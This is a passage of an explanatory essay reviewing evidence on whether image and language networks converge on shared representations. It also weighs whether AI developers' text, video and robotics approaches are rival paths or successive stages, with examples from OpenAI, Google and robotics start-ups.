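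Deeper networks can also score higher by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that makes 768 comparisons, and chance is likely to inflate the highest of 768 scores more than the highest of ten.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole comparison many times. This gave them a threshold, τ, that unrelated data would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

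(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of image and language networks. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and the shared-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. It thus removed much of the evidence that the networks' overall arrangements converge, but not the evidence that their neighbourhoods do. The networks also agreed on which items were close to each other but not on how close. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

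### From 1,024 pictures to 15 million

Counting shared neighbours can also overstate how alike two networks are when the sample has only 1,024 pictures. If only three of them show cars, any two networks that recognize cars will probably give each car the same neighbours. With millions of pictures, the neighbours might differ even though both sets are sensible, because an image network could place a car nearest to another in the same pose, while a language model could place its caption nearest to one about the same model of car.

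*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving the networks larger collections to search. It also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether the distances between all pairs of items fall in the same order in two networks.

| Measure | Collection | Agreement between image and language networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 closest neighbours | 1,024 pairs | 0.135 |
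| 10 closest neighbours | 15 million pairs | 0.008 |
| CKA | ImageNet pictures with long captions | 83–92% of the level between two image networks |
| RSA | ImageNet pictures with long captions | 51–58% of the level between two image networks |

The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection of that size. But the harder test does not fully explain the fall, because pairs of language models and pairs of image networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections.

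Agreement between text and images held steady only when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection to cover the closest 1 per cent, or 150,000 items in a collection of 15 million. The ten closest of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent, so the original test mostly measured whether networks sort things into similar broad groups. By this reasoning, the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction is also about broad groups. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports this, reporting that text and image networks are much more alike in how they arrange clusters than in how they arrange the items within each cluster.

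Short captions explain part of the difference. When Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures, agreement between text and image networks rose with caption length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They conclude that the two kinds of network organize fine detail differently. But they also found that within a single category of pictures, agreement measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA) reached 77–85 per cent of the level between image networks, a higher percentage than for the whole collection. The networks may share more detail than the neighbour scores suggest.

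Agreement scores are also higher when each picture is paired with exactly one caption. They fell when the researchers used 11 captions for each picture or 12 pictures for each caption. The researchers attribute the drop to the measure, which can't distinguish a real disagreement from a difference in how many similar items each side contains.

The link between language ability and alignment has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. Among the newer and stronger models, those with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer aligned more closely with an image network. The link partly held when ability was measured by text prediction or common sense. The study used only one family of image networks, so better image networks might still allow closer alignment.

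Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but notes that there is no consensus on what networks are converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks kinds of agreement by how demanding they are. In that ranking, the hypothesis claims the most demanding kind, but its main evidence, the overlap of neighbours, is close to the least demanding. That seems a fair description of the dispute, since text and image networks evidently agree on broad categories, which is less than a shared model of reality.

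### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange the same things in the same way, a program should be able to translate between them without being told which items correspond, just as a person could match two unlabelled maps of a country by the pattern of its cities. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for embeddings, the lists of numbers that a text model produces for a whole passage.

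Their program, vec2vec, receives a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different passages, so it never has the same passage in both forms. It learns as follows:

1. It translates embeddings from each model into the other's format.
2. A separate network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and training rewards vec2vec for fooling it.
3. Training penalizes vec2vec if translating an embedding there and back does not return the original.
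4. It also penalizes vec2vec if passages that were similar before translation are no longer similar afterwards.

The researchers then compared each translation with 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. Between Granite and GTR, two text models with different designs, the closest real embedding belonged to the right passage 99 per cent of the time. For another pair of models, removing step 4 reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

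These results are strong evidence that some text models share more than broad categories, since vec2vec had to distinguish thousands of passages. But when researchers trained vec2vec on questions and encyclopedia text and tested it on medical records, its accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the models.

Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with the same modality and training objective. They came closest to testing a different kind of network with CLIP, which learned to match text with pictures. The best translation into CLIP's format was right 35 per cent of the time, and the worst was almost never right. But CLIP was processing text, so the test doesn't show that vec2vec can translate a picture into words.

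### Captions and the visual cortex

If representations reflect the world rather than the design of a network, they might also resemble those in the brain. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. They turned other people's captions for the photographs into embeddings with MPNet, a language model trained only on text. A linear function of the embeddings predicted activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to things such as faces and places.

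The method also worked in reverse. The researchers predicted an embedding from a person's brain activity and looked up the closest of 3.1 million captions, which often described the photograph well. Whole captions matched brain activity better than lists of the objects in the picture or averages of the captions' individual words.

However, scrambling the words of a caption barely changed its embedding (the correlation between the original and scrambled versions was 0.91). Such an embedding may hardly distinguish a glass on a table from a table on a glass, a weakness it shares with CLIP. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) similarly finds that a language model's agreement with the brain depends largely on which concepts a caption mentions. The agreement was already present in the model's first layer, before the model had done much to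 process the sentence, and its strength there almost perfectly predicted its strength in later layers.

The captions are also a problem for the comparison. Someone who writes "a glass is about to fall off a table" has already recognized the objects, judged where they are and decided what matters, and the language model receives the results of that work. Its agreement with the visual cortex is therefore partly agreement between the caption writer and the person in the scanner. This helps to explain why *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that people's judgements of how similar scenes were matched activity in much the same visual regions, whether they judged from pictures or from sentences.

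Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, replaced the captions with ones written by five image-and-text models. The longer and more visual captions predicted brain activity better than the original ones, which averaged 11 words, and the best predicted it almost as well as image networks did. This shows that the earlier result did not depend on one set of captions, but the models that wrote the new captions had also processed the pictures.

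Language models given further training to place sentences of similar meaning close together matched the brain better than models trained only to predict the next word. MPNet had also had this further training, so some of the agreement may come from that stage rather than from ordinary pretraining on text.

### What shared neighbours leave out

Two models can represent the same items as similar to one another and still differ in skill. Huh and colleagues found that language models more closely aligned with an image network also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics, but stronger language models might both align better and score higher for other reasons. Alignment also does not give one network another's abilities. Han and colleagues' text-only models, for example, still needed training on images before they could answer questions about pictures.

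Physical knowledge is harder still to infer from neighbours. Suppose two photographs show the same glass, one in the middle of a table and one half over the edge. Image and language networks would probably place the two close together, which would raise the alignment score whether or not either network could predict in which photograph the glass will fall. Tests with video have not settled this. Gröger and colleagues found that stronger language models shared more neighbours with large video networks, while Koepke and colleagues found only a slight rise, but neither group tested whether the networks could predict what happens next.

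*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. It also argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis should examine how systems use their representations in tasks. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling makes it unlikely that the shared neighbours are pure coincidence. The argument about tasks is harder to dismiss, because most of the evidence comes from networks that only had to encode a picture or a caption.

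*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) partly meets that demand by comparing how representations affect what models produce. For each word, the researchers found the change to a language model's internal numbers that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They did the same for the categories of an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted to some of the words, approximately converted one model's changes into another's, even for words and categories not used in the fitting. When the researchers rotated a word's change into the text input of an image generator, a different object appeared in the picture. The models therefore share structure that affects their output. However, these experiments concern the names of things, where agreement was already strongest.

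Even if all models converged on the same representation, some starting points would be more practical than others. Huh and colleagues argue that scale may be enough to reach this representation, but that some methods reach it more efficiently. Their hypothesis also implies that images should help to train language models and text should help to train vision models, though experiments have so far found clearer gains for vision. In 2024, Huh and colleagues had not yet seen the same level of convergence in robotics, which they attributed partly to a shortage of varied data. If robot recordings eventually led to the same representation as web text, they would still be a much more expensive way to reach it.

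## Rival paths or stages of one path: the arguments and the developers' choices

Even if every starting point led to the same representation, a developer would still have to decide what to fund first. The approaches are rivals if money spent on one does little to advance the others, and stages of one path if finishing one completes some of the work the next one requires.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a good language model costs 80 units, a robot model built from scratch costs 60, and a robot model built on top of the language model costs 20. Building them in sequence would then cost 100, compared with 140 for building them separately. The sequence is cheaper unless starting with text causes problems that cost more than 40 to fix. If the language model contributed nothing, the robot model would cost 60 either way, and the two projects would compete for the budget.

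### Why the approaches might be rivals

Greg Brockman, the president of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, made the best-known case that the paths are rivals in 2026, soon after the company closed its video generator Sora. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kantrowitz that Sora was on "a different branch of the tech tree" and that pursuing both branches was very hard. He said OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

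Researchers at OpenAI had already been competing for computing power. They apply to senior executives for credits, and *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that people who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, pointed to projects on long-term questions beyond any single product. Jerry Tworek, who had led the work on o1, left in January 2026. His memo said he wanted to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" (TechBriefly, 2026).

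The approaches also tend to use different model designs. Bill Peebles, then head of Sora, points out in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that Sora uses diffusion, unlike most language models. A company pursuing both approaches has to develop and run two kinds of model.

But Brockman divides the branches by architecture rather than by modality. OpenAI kept its image generator because it uses the GPT architecture, and he counts speech as part of the same model for the same reason. The "text models" he expects to reach AGI therefore also handle images and sound. His argument doesn't count against training a GPT-style network on video, much as Meta trained Chameleon on images converted into tokens.

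A company with a lead can also use its sales to fund further training. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects a modest profit on enormous sales to cover the cost of training. Better models then bring in more customers, whose payments fund the next model. A robotics company with few customers can't fund its training this way and has to keep persuading investors to provide the money.

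However, trailing approaches in AI have overtaken leading ones before. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules, but every large language model today is a neural network. That recovery took decades, and few start-ups have enough money to wait that long.

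### Sora's closure and possible return

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut down the Sora app, six months after launching it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January. Sora also used a lot of computing power. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for Sora, but the deal ended before either company paid anything. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business and coding before a possible share sale.

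Neither these reasons nor Altman's later explanation concerns whether video can lead to general AI. As 龙 reports, Altman said that in early 2025 OpenAI worried that its revenue would not keep up with the computing it was buying, so it started consumer and media products, partly to use the processors. Revenue then grew faster than anyone expected. Sora presumably went from using spare processors to taking them from products that earned more.

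Brockman did give a scientific reason for concentrating on text models. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far they can go, and that the answer was AGI. His example was a physicist who gave a model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution twelve hours later. This is good evidence that such models can reason about physics, but it doesn't show that they could learn everything else general AI requires. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" when asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. He also called the decision a matter of "sequencing and timing", which treats the approaches as stages, at least over a long enough period.

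Other researchers reject his claim that the question is settled. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* cites François Chollet, who defines intelligence as learning new skills efficiently and ranks current language models very low by that measure. His judgement now needs updating because it predates GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the foundation he co-founded. In the same article, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind defends language models by comparing next-token prediction to evolution, another simple rule that produced complex results at scale.

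In October, seven months after the closure, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Sora might return. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that Peebles had founded with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and the former Dropbox executive Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would customize Sora for film-makers, but it was unclear whether OpenAI would share the model's parameters. Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* adds that OpenAI would receive a stake in the start-up in return and that the parties had not finalized the deal.

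A revived Sora would be a film-making tool, so the plan does not reverse OpenAI's research decision. It does show that a company can shelve a model and find a use for it later, though the person who led the research now works elsewhere. The Information also notes that Google and xAI continued with video while OpenAI withdrew, so OpenAI's choice does not settle the matter for the field.

### Why they might be stages of one path

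Much of the evidence that these approaches are stages of one path comes from developers' own systems, in which money spent on one approach lowered the cost of another. Physical Intelligence built its robot controller π0 on an image-and-text model that Google had released, so it did not have to pay for that model's pretraining. NVIDIA built DreamZero on a video generator. Meta needed a language model for its video encoder to answer questions.

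Developers can also add missing skills later, as DeepSeek did when it used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematics. Adding skills sometimes damages existing ones, as when the smaller PaLM-E lost language ability. In the invented example, repairing such damage would be the extra cost. Most robotics companies still start with a pretrained model despite this risk, though that may be partly because of which models were available to download.

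Some companies that look like rivals are closer to suppliers. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists a July 2026 article on generating simulated worlds for training and testing robot controllers. If the method works well, robotics companies will need fewer hours of teleoperation, regardless of what data they first trained their controllers on.

Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, contrasts language models with world models, which she says "learn the statistical structure of space and time". Her June 2026 essay, also covered in the Associated Press article *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), divides world models into three kinds. Renderers produce convincing pictures and are the most commercially viable today, but robots can't learn much from them. Simulators reproduce the physical structure of a place, and planners predict what a robot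 should do.

Li's contrast fits both views, since a robot may need to understand instructions as well as space. But World Labs also expects one model to eventually do the work of all three kinds, which favors the stages view. The company sells software that generates and reconstructs 3D scenes, so it would benefit if that work led to robot planning.

Others expect the approaches to stay separate. Steve Jang, an investor in several world-model companies, told the Associated Press that he doubts there will be "one large, dense model to rule them all". He expects many kinds of model for different purposes, such as weather prediction. Many kinds could remain in use even if one became general, because a smaller model is often cheaper for a single job.

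### Whether a language model could build the rest

The most ambitious argument for starting with text is that a language model could do the later research itself. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the Claude language models, largely to businesses and programmers. *The Day After AGI*, a summary of a January 2026 session at the World Economic Forum in Davos, reports that he described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research speed up the creation of the next models. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two.

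Applied to the choice of modality, the argument has three steps:

1. Training on text and code can produce a system that does AI research well.
2. That system can invent and build good world models and robot controllers faster than people can.
3. A developer that starts with text can therefore acquire the other abilities later, at a much lower cost.

OpenAI has a similar aim, since Chen describes its research plan as leading "towards an automated researcher". The programs Astra wrote to simulate the ARC-AGI-3 games are a small example of the second step, although those games are far easier to simulate than a kitchen.

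One reply is that the automated researcher may also lack whatever is missing from text. For example, if training on text leaves a model unable to tell when a simulation has stopped resembling reality, it may design poor simulators and then approve them. Running a thousand copies would not help if they all had the same flaw.

How much this matters depends on the ingredient. People built sonar without being able to echolocate, and AlphaZero's programmers could not play chess as well as it did. A researcher with no sense of touch might design a robot with one, provided it could measure whether the robot worked. It would be a more serious problem if the researcher could not learn from its own failed experiments, because research depends on such learning.

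At the same session, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a program can check the results, while natural science also requires good hypotheses and experiments. He considered it an open question whether the loop could run without people, and thought world models and continual learning might be essential if it could not.

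Robotics has the same difficulty as natural science. An automated researcher might write a new controller overnight, but robots could still take months to collect the recordings needed. More robots would shorten the wait, and good simulation might avoid much of it. The third step therefore depends partly on how well simulated practice transfers to real objects, and faster programming does not guarantee good transfer.

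### Three answers at Davos

Kahn reports that Hassabis called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, but gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching it within the decade. Hassabis thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs, and listed as candidates learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

Some of Hassabis's disagreement with Amodei comes from how they define general AI. Hassabis requires it to have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. A system could do most intellectual tasks, and so count as general AI in the sense used here, long before it met that standard.

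At a separate event in Davos, LeCun repeated his view that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. "We need the real world," he said. LeCun, whose company AMI Labs has not announced a product, called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" and complained that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench".

LeCun and Hassabis both think today's language models fall short of general AI, but only LeCun treats them as the wrong path. Google could fill the gaps Hassabis lists by changing how Gemini learns and remembers. LeCun wants a different design at the centre of the system, although the system could still use a language model to talk to people.

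Each of the three men recommends roughly what his company is developing. This is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it's only weak evidence that the arguments are wrong, because people also start or join companies that match what they already believe. LeCun, for example, had criticized language models for years before he had a company to promote.

### Google develops all of them

Google has pursued more than one path at once. Transformer reports that in early 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world". In March the lab introduced Gemini Robotics, a robot controller built on Gemini, and in May Hassabis said Google was working to extend Gemini into a world model.

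Google also uses these systems together. For example, Gemini 4 Argon planned a robot's task for Genie 4 to generate. Google therefore has less to lose if one approach falls short, and an advance in one group can help another.

Few companies could afford this. Google earns large profits from advertising and designs its own AI chips, so the shortage that Brockman described constrains it less. Much of the case for rivalry depends on one company's limited budget and would weaken if computing became cheaper.

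Pursuing several approaches at once may still hold back a developer's language models. In *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, Shapira calls the October release of Gemini 4 Argon "lukewarm" and links to a report that Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI. Neither fact shows that work on world models held Gemini back, since releases disappoint and people change jobs for many reasons. An agent using Argon also has the highest score on NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark, so Google's general model is not obviously behind at controlling robots.

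### OpenAI dissolves its second robotics team

At the start of 2026 OpenAI also expected to combine approaches. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI is back in robotics*, the company's robotics team had grown out of a world-simulation research programme led by Aditya Ramesh, which took in the Sora team after the Sora app closed. In March an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the Sora researchers would continue their work on simulation to advance robotics. As with NVIDIA's DreamZero, the idea was that a robot controller could reuse what a video generator had learned about movement.

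By November OpenAI had changed its mind. It told Shao that its researchers had begun the year assuming that models such as Sora were the best basis for robotics, but that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had since proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI therefore dissolved the separate team, moving the researchers into the main research organization under Chen and the hardware and applied robotics teams into the product organization under Brockman. OpenAI says it is still developing a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to show in public in 2027.

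Astra's scores on simulated robot tasks make this explanation plausible, but OpenAI's explanation to Shao did not compare Astra with a controller built on Sora. Published results so far show only that a much larger general model can do better on some tests, not that video was a poor foundation for robots.

Financial pressure may also explain the choice. Shao reports that OpenAI had operating losses of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, while it was trying to close a funding round and preparing for a possible share sale in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to abandon "side quests". Using one general model for both office work and robots should cost less than developing a separate model for each.

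Both explanations can be true, because the discovery that Astra can control robots makes the saving possible. If OpenAI only wanted to cut costs, the humanoid would be an obvious project to drop, since it is expensive and earns nothing yet. But a company about to sell shares also has good reason to describe a cut as progress. It would help to know whether OpenAI now trains its general models on large amounts of video and robot data. If it does, it is still using Sora's data source after closing the Sora branch.

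Many robotics companies have reason to resist OpenAI's conclusion because they raised money on the premise that robots need a specialized AI model. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist, said it was unclear whether any current model would dominate robotics in the long run. Altman, by contrast, told an interviewer in July that robots would have a breakthrough like ChatGPT's within two or three years.

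### Money and people behind each approach

The frontier laboratories have far more money than the start-ups that bet on other approaches.

| Company | Main starting point | Reported money | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Video, predicted in abstract form | $1.03 billion raised in March 2026 | No product yet |
| World Labs | Images, video and 3D data | $8.2 billion purchase price agreed with AMD | Software for generating and reconstructing scenes |
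| Physical Intelligence | A web-trained model, then robot recordings | $600 million raised in November 2025, at a value of $5.6 billion | Robot controllers |
| Figure | Data for humanoid robots | More than $1 billion committed by September 2025, at a value of $39 billion | Humanoid robots |
| OpenAI | Mainly text and code, with other modalities | $10.9 billion operating loss in one quarter of 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and access to models |

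Bloomberg reported the figures for Physical Intelligence, and Figure announced its own. The amounts are not directly comparable, because a funding round may have to last for years, a purchase price goes to a company's owners, and an operating loss excludes spending covered by revenue. Even so, at the rate of its reported loss, OpenAI would use up all the money AMI Labs raised in about nine days. Bloomberg also reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in its new round.

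Staff numbers are harder to compare. OpenAI's robotics and language researchers now belong to the same organization, and someone who improves Astra's spatial reasoning may be helping both programmers and robots. At Google, the same engineers can contribute to both Gemini and a robot controller built on it.

Some prominent researchers, including LeCun and Tworek, have moved towards the less-funded approaches. Louis Castricato gave up a doctorate on language models to found Overworld, which builds playable worlds, because he thought only applications were left to work on. Their departures show that some experienced people doubt the main approach, but many others with similar experience have stayed.

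Spending shows what executives and investors expect to be profitable, and it determines which ideas get a serious test, but it doesn't show which approach could reach general AI with the least money. Companies can make money from language models that do office work long before those models are general, so an investor might prefer them even while believing that robots or video would get closer to general AI. The start-ups' large valuations are also weak evidence, because an investor can sensibly back a company with a one-in-ten chance of success if the reward is large enough.

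Unequal spending also makes some results more informative than others. If AMI Labs matched a frontier laboratory at planning unfamiliar physical tasks while using a small fraction of the computing power, that would be strong evidence for LeCun's approach. If it did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the frontier laboratory's larger budget could have made up for a worse method.
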